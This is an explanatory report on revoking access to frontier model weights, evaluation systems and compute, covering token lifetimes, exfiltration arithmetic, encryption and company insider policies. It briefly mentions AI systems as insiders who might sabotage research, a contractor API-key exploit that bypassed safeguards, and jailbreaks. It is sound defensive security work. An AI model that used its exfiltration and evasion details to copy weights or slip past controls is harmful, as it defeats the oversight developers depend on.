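# Revoking Staff and Vendor Access to Frontier Model Weights, Evaluation Systems and Compute

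## What access to frontier AI systems consists of, and what revoking it can do

When an AI company revokes someone's access, it withdraws that person's permission to use the systems on which it builds, tests and runs its models. The person may be an employee, a contractor or an outside evaluator, and the reason may be anything from the end of a project to suspected espionage. This report focuses on frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Their makers include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Revocation raises computer security questions about how quickly a permission stops working and what its holder could have done beforehand. It also raises questions of law and fairness, because the person who loses access may have done nothing wrong.

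### Weights, evaluation systems and compute

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), concentrates on weights because they hold the results of all the expensive work of developing a model, in a form that a thief can copy. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) now puts the cost of developing a closed model, whose weights the developer does not release, at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost, though they still need chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. But RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand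 tokens (word fragments), and thought a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. A thief can also remove the safety training, as Lisa Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights.

A person needs read permission to copy a model's weights and write permission to alter them. The *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal from Anthropic (2026), counts both unauthorised copying and malicious modification as critical safety incidents. Most people who use a model at work need neither permission, because they send it prompts and get text back. RAND observed that most work with weights could go through interfaces that resist copying. A company that wants to withdraw someone's access to a model therefore has to know which kind of access they had.

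Evaluation systems are the test sets, graders, sandboxes (sealed-off environments for trying models out), logs and unreleased model versions that a developer uses to measure what a model can do. Some of those versions are more dangerous than any commercially available model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, lists "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual safeguards, and "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. Someone with access to these models can misuse them without stealing anything.

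They can also learn how to get around the public product's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving American and British government testers unprotected models, details of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities and live scores from its classifiers, the filters that detect harmful exchanges. Testers need this material to do the job properly, but an attacker could use it to plan ways past those protections. Someone who can edit a grader, rather than just read its output, can also change a result that a decision to release a model depends on.

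Compute means the chips and clusters on which models train and run, and the software that schedules the work. Permission to submit jobs lets a person train or run models at the company's expense. Permission to change other people's jobs makes sabotage possible. Thiergart regards this as a growing danger, because covert interference with training may show up only as gradual underperformance and wasted resources. A running model's weights sit in the memory of the machines that run it, so an administrator of those machines may be able to reach the weights without being on any list of people authorised to read them. Thiergart added in 2025 that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' laptops, and closing a cluster account does not cut off access to those copies.

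### Who holds access

Researchers who train and study models have access to frontier AI systems, as do the engineers who run the clusters. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many of these people should be able to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls sharply, for instance to the "low tens", while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Better interfaces would ease the dispute by letting people work with a model without being able to copy it.

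A cloud company's technician may have physical access to a machine that processes weights without being authorised to read them. Deleting an account in the developer's own system doesn't remove that physical access, so the cloud company has to deactivate the technician's badge.

Contractors usually hold narrower permissions, though not always as narrow as the developer believes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, firms whose workers rate and correct model outputs, exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software call a model. Nobody took weights, but the contractors used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could also access Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without filters to block dangerous biology.

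Some outside evaluators have recently gained much more access to AI developers' systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story of October 2026, reports that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now have Anthropic hardware, office space and system access roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The consulting firm Accenture will also supply evaluators, according to The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised outside evaluators similar access. Other testers work from their own premises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that cyber evaluators and some early partners test unreleased models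 with reduced safeguards.

Security teams call all these people insiders because they have authorised access. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic also applies the word to AI systems and plans to watch for concerning behaviour by insiders "both human and AI". Employment rights and claims to a hearing concern only the human insiders.

### Losing access, losing the job

Access can end in several ways that people often conflate. Access granted for a fixed period, such as a week, expires without a further decision. Suspension withdraws access temporarily while the company establishes the facts. Revocation withdraws it with no set end date, though the person may still be employed. An employee who transfers to other work should lose the old role's permissions and gain new ones. Dismissal ends the employment and should end every permission too, but someone has to remove those permissions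 separately on the systems that hold them, so a dismissed engineer may still have a working credential.

Staff can lose access to a model while keeping their jobs. In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, but it restricted only their use of the models, not their employment, and accused none of them of wrongdoing. The government was concerned about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic went further than required and disabled the models for all customers, without trying to sort them by nationality.

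### What revocation cannot undo

Revoking a person's access stops future use, but it does not recall files they have already copied, make them forget what they know, or repair anything they altered. A dataset they corrupted stays corrupted until somebody finds and fixes the problem.

How much revoking access helps depends on the asset. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so copying them is slow and the defender has a chance to notice. Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards lists limits on outgoing bandwidth and two-person authorisation among the company's protections for weights. The architecture is far smaller, and RAND noted that it can leave "in the mind of an engineer". Thiergart observed that an algorithmic secret may be a couple of lines of code. Revoking a researcher's access on their last day may therefore protect the weights almost completely but do almost nothing to protect the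 research.

The public record, though limited, is consistent with this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Both can be true if a leak is not counted as a theft. Thefts of research are better documented. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that at least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen, and says there are probably many unreported cases. It also warns that a company can protect its public product well while leaving weight storage, training infrastructure and internal code comparatively exposed.

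### How well companies guard against insiders

Much of the vocabulary for this comes from RAND, which interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a system can withstand.

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can likely stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making wholly untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunists making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks |
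| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the most capable states (not achievable in 2024, in RAND's judgement) |

For revocation, the important step is from SL2 to SL3. RAND left insiders out of SL2, though it called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could meet SL2 without an insider threat programme or a rule that two people must approve a sensitive operation.

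Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels in its safety policy. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it recommends SL2 for models that could give certain help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. However, DeepMind follows the goals and principles of RAND's levels, not the concrete measures listed under each, so a company can claim a level without implementing all the measures RAND lists for it.

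Nobody has published an audit of frontier AI companies against RAND's list, so outside estimates of their security levels are informed guesses. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some much lower. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, put OpenAI slightly above SL2 and accepted Google DeepMind's claim to SL2. It found it very implausible that xAI, which develops the Grok models, could protect its critical model information from a motivated thief who lacked state backing. *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed frontier companies higher, at broadly SL3 in 2026, though it also took a run of lapses at Anthropic as evidence of a low baseline of security. The upward trend is believable, but it would be rash to assume that any particular company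 has reached SL3 for insiders, especially since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had made no public security commitments at all.

### Reports from inside OpenAI

The most detailed public account of how much an ordinary employee can access is a Reuters investigation that The Indian Express carried in November 2026. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company kept most of its code in a single repository. Anybody who could access the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation had been on Slack and GitHub. Three of the people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, such as the sandboxes where researchers stress-test new models, though staff often modified them.

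OpenAI disputes the implication more than the facts. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate repositories under strict controls, that the shared repository contains neither the weights nor other critical details of its models, and that it now reviews internal tools regularly. The sources are anonymous and some of what they describe is past practice, but one part of their account has outside support. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July its researchers broke into ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared repository.

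Such a repository's size once gave it some protection, because an intruder had to find the valuable parts. AI agents can now do that searching, so an employee with a few unsupervised hours can extract more than before, and closing the account afterwards achieves less. NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* reported that Anthropic announced a different approach in 2025, with "multiple clearance levels" and permissions set by role. In October 2026, however, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive model details.

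### Two ways to be wrong

When a company decides whether to revoke someone's access, it risks leaving a dangerous person inside. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged a man, then an engineer at OpenAI, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia while in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him. If the allegations are true, he could do much of this with his ordinary permissions. A Google employee took thousands of pages of confidential AI material; police arrested him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

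The company can also lock out someone who is innocent or merely inconvenient. The June 2026 directive did this to a whole category of people at once, in an industry that, by Thiergart's account, depends on a very high proportion of technical staff who are not US citizens. Dissenters can be locked out less obviously, because RAND's SL3 is meant to stop "disgruntled employees", and a worker who thinks the company reckless can easily look like one. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", arguing that China could infiltrate the company, and shared it with some board members. In an access log, an employee gathering evidence for a memo like that may be hard to distinguish from one gathering documents to steal.

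Any rule that makes one of these mistakes rarer tends to make the other more common. The harm they do also differs, because a company can lift a mistaken suspension the next morning but cannot undo the copying of a model. This is a good reason to suspend early on thin evidence. It becomes a weaker reason with every week the suspension lasts, and it does not justify permanent revocation on the same evidence.

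## Designing access so that it can be withdrawn

Suspending someone early does little good if their permissions keep working for the rest of the day. How quickly their access ends depends on decisions engineers made long before anyone was suspected, such as how long a login lasts and where each server looks up permissions.

### From identity to resource

Suppose a researcher wants to open a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. The company's directory holds the researcher's identity, a record of who they are and which team they belong to. The researcher proves that identity with a credential, such as a password, a hardware key or a cryptographic certificate. The login service checks the credential and opens a session, usually by issuing a token, a signed piece of data that the researcher's software presents to other systems instead of logging in again. The server that stores the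 checkpoint (the resource) then checks the token to determine whether to send the file.

Revocation has to take effect at every step.

| Step | What the company must do | What may keep working if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Disable the person's record in the directory | New logins |
| Credential | Cancel every password, key and certificate the person holds | Scripts, and accounts that bypass the directory |
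| Session | End open sessions and reject existing tokens | Tokens, until they expire |
| Resource | Remove the permission and close open connections | Downloads and jobs already under way |

After someone's directory record is disabled, their existing tokens may still work, because many servers check only a token's signature and expiry date and don't check with the login service whether the person still works there. Passwords that a team shares also keep working. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards agency's catalogue of safeguards, therefore calls for organisations to change a shared account's credentials whenever someone leaves the group.

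Control AC-3(8) in the same catalogue covers the timing of revocation and leaves the rules to each organisation. NIST notes that someone removed from a group may keep access to a file until they next try to open it. If an organisation needs immediate revocation and its system cannot provide it, the organisation has to find another way, such as withholding the encryption keys for model weights.

### Roles, attributes and access lists

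Companies usually assign permissions to a job role, such as "evaluation engineer", rather than to each person. Under this system, called role-based access control, taking someone out of a role removes the permissions that came with it. However, NIST points out that a role can give its holders more access than their own work requires. People who change teams may also accumulate roles, and whoever revokes their access then has to find them all.

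Under attribute-based control, a server decides each request as it arrives by applying a rule to facts about the person and the request, such as employment status, current project, device and time of day. This suits suspension well, because the company changes one attribute, "suspended", and the person loses access to every resource whose rule checks it. If the suspension proves mistaken, changing the attribute back restores exactly the permissions they had before, and nobody has to reconstruct a list of roles. But the suspension fails wherever a rule omits the attribute or a server holds an old value for it. Attribute-based control can also lock people out by accident. One of NIST's examples is a system that automatically adjusts privileges when someone works outside their normal hours, as many AI researchers do.

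Either scheme needs a record of who may use what. An access list is stored with the resource and names the people and groups allowed to use it. Revoking access means deleting a name, and a reviewer can read the list to see who remains. Groups complicate this because they can contain other groups. A researcher deleted from a checkpoint's list may still have access through a group nested inside a listed group. A company therefore needs a tool that expands nested groups and shows everyone who has access.

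### Why capabilities are hard to recall

A capability is a token that grants access to whoever presents it, because the server checks only that the token is genuine. Many API keys and shareable download links work this way. Holders can pass a capability on without asking an administrator, which makes it convenient but also hard to revoke.

Redell's doctoral thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974), describes the problem of withdrawing access. Suppose program A gives program B a capability to use object X and later trusts B less. A can send B a weaker capability, but B may have kept the original and may have given copies to others, so A has to assume that B still has every privilege it ever received.

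Redell considered several remedies and found problems with most of them. The system could search all its memory for copies, but it would have to halt everything else during the search. It could forbid copying, but then B could not pass the capability to another program it calls for help. The owner of X could change X's identifier, but that would invalidate every capability for X, including those held by people who had done nothing wrong.

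The remedy that works is for A to keep the real capability and give B only the right to call a "caretaker", a small intermediary program that holds a capability for X and uses it on B's behalf. When A weakens or removes the caretaker's capability, all of B's copies stop working, wherever they are. Redell also designed a lighter version without a separate program. A puts its capability into a small block of memory, a "link segment", and gives B an indirect capability. The system can follow this indirect capability to X, but B cannot use it to extract A's capability.

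These links can form chains. If B wants to share X with D, B creates another link, and the system grants D only the privileges that every link in the chain allows. A can therefore cut off B and everyone who got access through B. B can cut off D, but not a colleague whom A authorised separately.

Some theorists nevertheless claimed to prove that capability systems could not enforce revocation. Miller and Shapiro replied in *Paradigm Regained* that the analysis behind those proofs covered only which program holds access to which object. It left out what an intermediary does when called, and revocation depends on that behavior.

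The copy-resistant interfaces that RAND recommended for weights are caretakers in Redell's sense. The interface has permission to read the weights, and the researcher has permission only to use the interface. Switching off the researcher's access to the interface leaves them with nothing they can use elsewhere. However, an interface that lets researchers download the weights loses this advantage as soon as someone downloads them.

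### The "new enemy" problem

Access lists can fail too, if a server consults an old copy. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that stores permissions for Google services such as Drive and YouTube. The system holds more than two trillion access lists and keeps copies in tens of data centres so that a server can usually check permissions nearby, but the nearby copy may be slightly out of date.

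"Zanzibar: Google's Consistent, Global Authorization System" gives two examples of how someone who has lost access can still see new content. In the first, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new material to the document. If a server checks Bob's request against a copy of the list from before his removal, Bob can read what Charlie added. In the second, Alice removes Bob from a folder, and Charlie then moves new documents into it, which take on the folder's permissions. If a server ignores the order of the two changes, Bob can see the documents. An AI company would have the same problem if it removed a suspended researcher from a project and the rest of the team then uploaded notes on the investigation, believing the researcher no longer had access.

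Checking the latest list every time would prevent this, but data centres around the world would have to synchronise before answering. Pang and colleagues judged that too slow and too vulnerable to outages. Zanzibar instead relies on Google's database, which timestamps every change and guarantees that if one change led to another, the second has the later timestamp. When someone edits a document, Zanzibar issues a marker called a "zookie", which encodes the current time, and the application stores it with the new content. Any later check on that content must use an access list at least as recent as the zookie. If Alice removed Bob at time *r* and Charlie added material at a later time *c*, the check uses a list from time *c* or after, which includes Bob's removal.

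The zookie, or timestamp token, stored with a document prevents a removed person from reading content added after the removal. A finished checkpoint does not change, so its zookie may predate the removal, and a slightly stale access list could still let the person in. Zanzibar also lets an application require permission data at least as recent as a particular change, including the removal itself. For weights, a company could check the latest list on every read. Google rejected that approach for Zanzibar, which handles millions of checks a second, but people open raw weights far less often.

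### The residual window

The residual window is the time between the event that should end someone's access and the moment when none of their credentials or sessions still works. It has four parts:

**residual window = detection + decision + propagation + remaining life of tokens and sessions**

Detection is the time until the company notices the event, and decision is the time from then until someone with authority orders access withdrawn. Propagation is the time until the login service and other systems receive that order and stop issuing tokens. In the worst case, the person gets a new token just before the systems stop issuing them, and it remains valid for its full lifetime.

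Suppose, for illustration, that a company takes two hours to notice a problem, half an hour to decide and five minutes to spread the instruction.

| | 8-hour token | 15-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 h | 2 h |
| Decision | 30 min | 30 min |
| Propagation | 5 min | 5 min |
| Remaining life, worst case | 8 h | 15 min |
| **Residual window** | **10 h 35 min** | **2 h 50 min** |

If the event happens at 9 a.m., the 8-hour token may work until 7:35 p.m. and the 15-minute token until 11:50 a.m. On average the token will be halfway through its life, so the windows are 6 hours 35 minutes and just under 2 hours 43 minutes, respectively.

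Shorter-lived tokens help much less when detection is slow. If the company takes two weeks to notice, the 15-minute token saves 7 hours and 45 minutes, which is only about 2% of the window. They help most when the company knows in advance that it will revoke access, as with a planned dismissal. Detection and decision then take no time, and the worst case falls from 8 hours 5 minutes to 20 minutes.

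The calculation assumes that the login service checks the person's status each time it renews a token. If the researcher's software can use a long-lived renewal credential to get new tokens without that check, the calculation should use that credential's lifetime. The last term depends on the longest-lived credential, so one forgotten API key with no expiry date can extend the window indefinitely.

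NIST's control AC-2(13) covers part of this window. It requires an organisation to disable a person's accounts within a set time of discovering that they pose a significant risk, and the organisation chooses that time. NIST counts someone as a significant risk if "reliable evidence" indicates that they intend to use their access to cause harm, or that an adversary will cause harm through them. Microsoft's *Configure identity access controls to meet FedRAMP High Impact level* gives a limit of one hour, which came from FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use. FedRAMP's current list, *Access Control (AC)*, includes AC-2(13) in two of its three baselines but no longer assigns a time. None of the three includes AC-3(8), the control on the timing of revocation.

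A one-hour limit is still a sensible target, but it is measured from discovery, so it doesn't address slow detection. A company could also meet the limit by disabling the account, even if an 8-hour token remained valid.

### Ending sessions before they expire

The alternative to short-lived tokens is to tell every system when a session should end. Until recently, companies had no common standard for doing this. Sessions often last days or weeks, according to the OpenID Foundation (2025), which sets standards for online identity. It says that systems relying on another organisation's login service had no way to receive security updates after the login. In September 2025 the foundation approved three final specifications, the Shared Signals standards, to fill that gap.

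*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) is a standard that defines messages for reporting changes that affect a user's access. When a company ends a session, its login service can send a "session revoked" message to the code host, the chat system and any other system that has agreed to receive it. The message can identify a single session, or a combination of user and device. Other messages report that a credential or a person's role has changed, that a laptop no longer meets security rules, or that someone's assessed risk level has risen. The standard covers "robotic" users as well as human ones, so a company could use it to stop AI agents that a suspended researcher had left running.

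In the worked example, if every server ended the session within a minute of receiving the message, the 8-hour token would leave a window of 2 hours 36 minutes, slightly shorter than the window with a 15-minute token and no messages. But any server that doesn't handle the message keeps accepting the token for up to eight hours. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for session, credential and device messages but doesn't require every product to support all three, so a buyer has to check that a product handles the session message.

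A message can also include whether an administrator, the user, an automatic policy or the system itself triggered the change, along with one reason for the company's logs and another for the user. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale made all of these fields optional, so a system can comply with the standard and still lock a person out without telling them why. An AI company should fill them in anyway, since doing so takes almost no effort and gives the person a reason they can respond to. It should be especially careful with risk levels, because a vendor's software may have produced the score from signals that nobody at the company has examined.

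### Access that expires by default

Just-in-time access leaves less access to revoke. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* describes a system in which nobody has persistent access to critical environments. Anyone who needs access asks a coworker for it, with a business justification, and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic says major technology companies already use this pattern widely, and even AI start-ups without large budgets can adopt it.

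If a researcher has no open grant when trouble starts, the company only has to block new ones. With an open grant, the researcher may keep access until it expires, so an 8-hour grant can be as bad as an 8-hour token.

People who can request access also have a kind of standing permission. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an Anthropic policy that put anyone who can request time-limited access to systems that process weights in the same category as people with persistent access. The policy classed both as "sophisticated" insider risks, which its ASL-3 security standard was not meant to withstand. Revocation therefore has to remove the ability to request access and cancel any requests already approved. Otherwise the company relies on the coworker who reviews a request to know that the requester is suspended.

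Requiring a second person's approval, as Anthropic does for weights, makes it harder for one insider to act alone. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to reduce the risk of collusion, and advises organisations to consider what happens when safety requires an immediate response. Two people should have to agree before anyone gets access to weights or regains it after a suspension, but one authorised person should be able to suspend an ordinary user, because a mistaken suspension is easy to lift.

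Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) notes that building a large model takes many teams, so many people end up with access to its weights. Its first line of defence is "least privilege", which means giving people only the access their work requires. It also proposes that few people be able to reach the weights on their own, with everyone else working through secure interfaces. This also makes revocation easier, because fewer people have permissions that would need to be withdrawn quickly.

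Shah and colleagues describe access review for customers, rather than staff, who want to use a model's dangerous capabilities. The customer states an intended use, reviewers compare it with a policy and check the customer's identity, and the developer then monitors whether the customer's queries fit the stated use. An employer could similarly compare what staff do with the reasons they gave for just-in-time access. If a researcher asked for a checkpoint to fix a bug and then copied a directory of unrelated files, the mismatch would stand out, and reviewers could ask about the copying instead of relying on a general impression that the researcher seemed disloyal.

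### Who can revoke the administrators

Administrators of the access system are the hardest people to remove from it, because one who expects to lose access can create a second account, extend the life of a token or delete the record of doing either. NIST counts account management and key management among the privileged roles whose assignments organisations should monitor, and tells organisations to revoke access when an assignment is no longer appropriate. It does not specify who should revoke an administrator's access.

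As a basic rule, no administrator should control their own permissions. A small group with a different manager can hold the power to remove administrators, and the system can send its logs somewhere administrators cannot edit them. Granting an administrator role should require two people, because an administrator with a hidden second account would still have access after the first was revoked.

The same powers allow one person to lock out everyone else, whether through malice, a stolen account or a badly written rule. Redell saw a version of this problem in ownership. An owner could revoke everybody's access to an object, so making B an owner so that B could cut off D would also let B cut off everyone else. Redell wanted each person to be able to revoke only the access they had passed on. By the same logic, a team leader should be able to suspend members of the team but not the whole research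 staff. The system should also require a second approval once anyone has suspended more than a handful of people in an hour.

Disputes between administrators need their own rule. If one administrator can remove another alone, whoever acts first takes control, but if removal always takes two people, a dangerous administrator keeps their powers while somebody looks for the second person. A reasonable compromise would let one person freeze an administrator's powers for an hour, after which the freeze lapses unless someone else confirms it. The person who orders the freeze should lose their own power to change permissions for the same hour, so that they cannot remove everyone else.

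A company also needs a way back in if these controls fail. NIST describes "accounts of last resort", for use when the network is down, which stay available and are never disabled automatically. Because a departing administrator could use such an account to keep access, the company should split each credential between two people, raise an alarm whenever anyone uses it, and replace it when either of them leaves. NIST also provides for an audited override, which lets people in designated roles bypass the normal controls under set conditions, such as a threat to life, and records that they did so.

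### What fast revocation costs

Every intermediary adds work. Redell expected that calling a caretaker to read a segment of memory would often take much more work than the read itself. This overhead is smaller for modern permission checks. Google's Zanzibar answers more than 95% of requests within 10 milliseconds, but Google needed thousands of servers to do that.

Short-lived tokens make everyone depend on the login service staying up. A 15-minute token must be renewed 32 times as often as an 8-hour one. Suppose the login service fails for ten minutes and people's tokens expire at evenly spread times. Two-thirds of the people at work would lose access during the failure with 15-minute tokens, compared with about 2% with 8-hour tokens. Zanzibar, Google's authorization system, was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years, which permits about five minutes of downtime a year,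 but few companies can count on that level of availability.

The company must also decide what a server does when it cannot check whether someone still has access. Refusing access stops legitimate work, and allowing it lets in anyone the company has just removed. Pang and colleagues write that Google's services would have to refuse. That is the right choice for weights, but it is less clearly right for a training run that has lasted weeks and fails because it could not renew a token. A job that uses a researcher's personal credentials can also fail when the company suspends that researcher, and the rest of the team then loses the work.

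Two-person approval also slows work, mostly at night and at weekends, and an approver who sees dozens of routine requests a day may stop reading them. Shah and colleagues accept that security measures of this kind are often costly and can slow development. A company can reserve fresh checks, short-lived tokens and second approvals for raw weights and the tools that change permissions, where a few extra hours of access could do permanent damage. Staff can keep longer sessions on systems where a few extra hours would do little harm.

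## Cutting off weights, training compute and evaluation systems

The harm from a few extra hours of access depends on the asset. Weights take time to copy, so those hours can let someone finish copying them. A job already scheduled on a training cluster will run even if its owner can no longer log in, and an evaluator who has read a secret test set already knows the questions. A company therefore needs a separate plan for each asset.

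### Weights: few copies, controlled keys

A company can withdraw access to weights most easily if it keeps them in few places, because it has to check each place that holds a copy. If the weights are only in one central store and on a known set of machines running the model, the company can cut someone off by changing permissions there.

Copies of a model's weights accumulate quickly. A training run saves checkpoints so it can restart after a hardware failure. A 60-day run that saves one every three hours produces 480, and the last few are nearly as capable as the finished model. Engineers also make compressed versions, experimental variants and backups, and someone usually still has a copy from an old debugging session. Anthropic lists restricted storage locations among its controls, and its older baseline standard called for strict rules on copies of weights within company networks.

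Encryption gives a company some control even over copies it has lost track of. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. The store encrypts the weights with a data key, and a separate key service guards that key.
2. When a machine starts, a security chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the result. Engineers call this attestation.
3. The key service compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software and releases the key only if they match.
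4. The machine decrypts the weights in its own memory.

The researcher never holds the key, so they can't use a copy of the encrypted file elsewhere. The company revokes their access by stopping them from starting jobs on approved machines. A few administrators can edit the approved list, and anyone who can do that alone can approve software that releases the weights. Changes to the list therefore need the same two-person rule as the weights.

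A machine that has already received the key keeps the decrypted weights in memory until it deletes them or shuts down. If the suspended person administers that machine, the company should disconnect it from the network before doing anything else.

Key rotation, or changing the encryption keys, achieves less than people often expect. Companies usually encrypt a file with a data key, then encrypt that key with a master key. Replacing the master key takes seconds, but anyone who has copied the data key can still use it. Replacing the data key means re-encrypting the whole file, which takes about 33 minutes for 2 terabytes at a gigabyte per second. Even then, the old key opens any encrypted copy taken earlier, so rotation helps if the person took only the key or only the file, but not if they took both.

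Destroying the old data key makes every forgotten copy encrypted with it unreadable, provided nobody has extracted the key. The company should first check that it doesn't need any of those copies, for example as evidence.

The company should order these steps by what it can't undo. It should close open transfers and sessions first, then cancel approved and pending access requests, then replace keys, and only then search for stray copies.

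### How much can leave in an hour

The amount of data a thief can take is the transfer rate multiplied by the time available. If a thief has one hour of remaining access to a 2-terabyte model, a connection of 1 gigabit per second (125 megabytes per second) lets them take up to 450 gigabytes, or 22.5% of the model. Limiting outgoing data to 10 megabits per second reduces this to 4.5 gigabytes, or about 0.2%.

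The other rows of this table use the 8-hour token from the earlier example, and a company that takes two weeks to notice anything.

| Time available | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 450 GB (22.5%) | 4.5 GB (0.2%) |
| 10 h 35 min | Whole model | 48 GB (2.4%) |
| 14 days | Whole model | 1.5 TB (76%) |
| **Time to copy the whole model** | **4 h 27 min** | **18.5 days** |

The lower limit gives the company more than two weeks to notice a theft, which isn't enough if noticing takes three. A thief can also shrink the file first. If the model stores each number in 16 bits, rounding to 4 bits cuts the file to 500 gigabytes, usually with a modest loss of quality. The faster connection then carries 90% of the model in an hour, and the slower one still carries under 1%.

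Part of a model is not much use by itself, but a thief can collect the rest later through another account. The limit therefore has to apply to the total amount of data leaving the secure environment, because two accomplices with separate allowances could take twice as much.

A tight network limit is practical for a system that mostly sends out text. At four bytes per token, 10 megabits per second is enough for about 300,000 tokens per second. A tight limit is much harder to impose on a research cluster, where people constantly move checkpoints and datasets, or on the connection that delivers new models to cloud partners. Those routes need exceptions, which a thief would try to use. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

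Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published in May 2025, called the company's own limits "preliminary". Anthropic expected eventually to make them so low that even an intruder who had compromised much of its system would struggle to remove the weights unnoticed. Building the limits had also required the company to learn how data leaves its systems. It also said it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. The report gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for a real model.

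Decoys are a sensible addition because slow detection can defeat even a strict limit. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans to plant fake model weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so a single access is good evidence of trouble, and it comes before the thief has found the real file.

### What companies promise about insiders

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compared twelve companies' policies and found that eleven covered the security of weights. But a company can promise to secure its weights without covering the people who have permission to access them, as Anthropic explicitly did.

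In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 security standard to a model, Anthropic amended a footnote in its safety policy. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 was meant to withstand. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) extended the exclusion to all "sophisticated" insiders, described earlier. The standard still covered "basic" insiders, who had no access to systems that process weights and could not request it.

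This limit is awkward for revocation because Anthropic did not promise that its standard would withstand the employees whose access to weights the company might need to revoke quickly. The time limits and second approvals described earlier do apply to these employees, but Anthropic did not claim that those controls would be enough.

Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). At this level of capability, the company was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a public model's safeguards, than through theft. In its view, the few employees who could steal a model did not change the risk much. For models that speed up AI research, it was worried about sabotage by the AI itself, which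 doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

The argument about weapons is reasonable if a thief keeps the model. It is weaker if the thief publishes it, because one theft then gives everyone a copy without safeguards. The developer can't recall those copies the way it can fix a jailbreak with an update.

A separate dispute concerned who counts as an insider. ASL-3 promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* pointed out that this includes teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres run Anthropic's models. The exclusion may cover those companies' staff if they count as insiders. Otherwise, Anthropic had promised to protect against people who can physically reach the machines.

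The footnote's wording allows either reading. It refers to "access to systems that process model weights" without specifying who employs the person or whether they are authorised to read the weights. One more sentence in the policy could have settled who the exclusion covered, although Anthropic did require partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats. The two sides also disagree about hardware. Cloud companies design some machines so that their own operators can't read a customer's memory, but sceptics think a skilled team with unlimited physical access could defeat most current designs.

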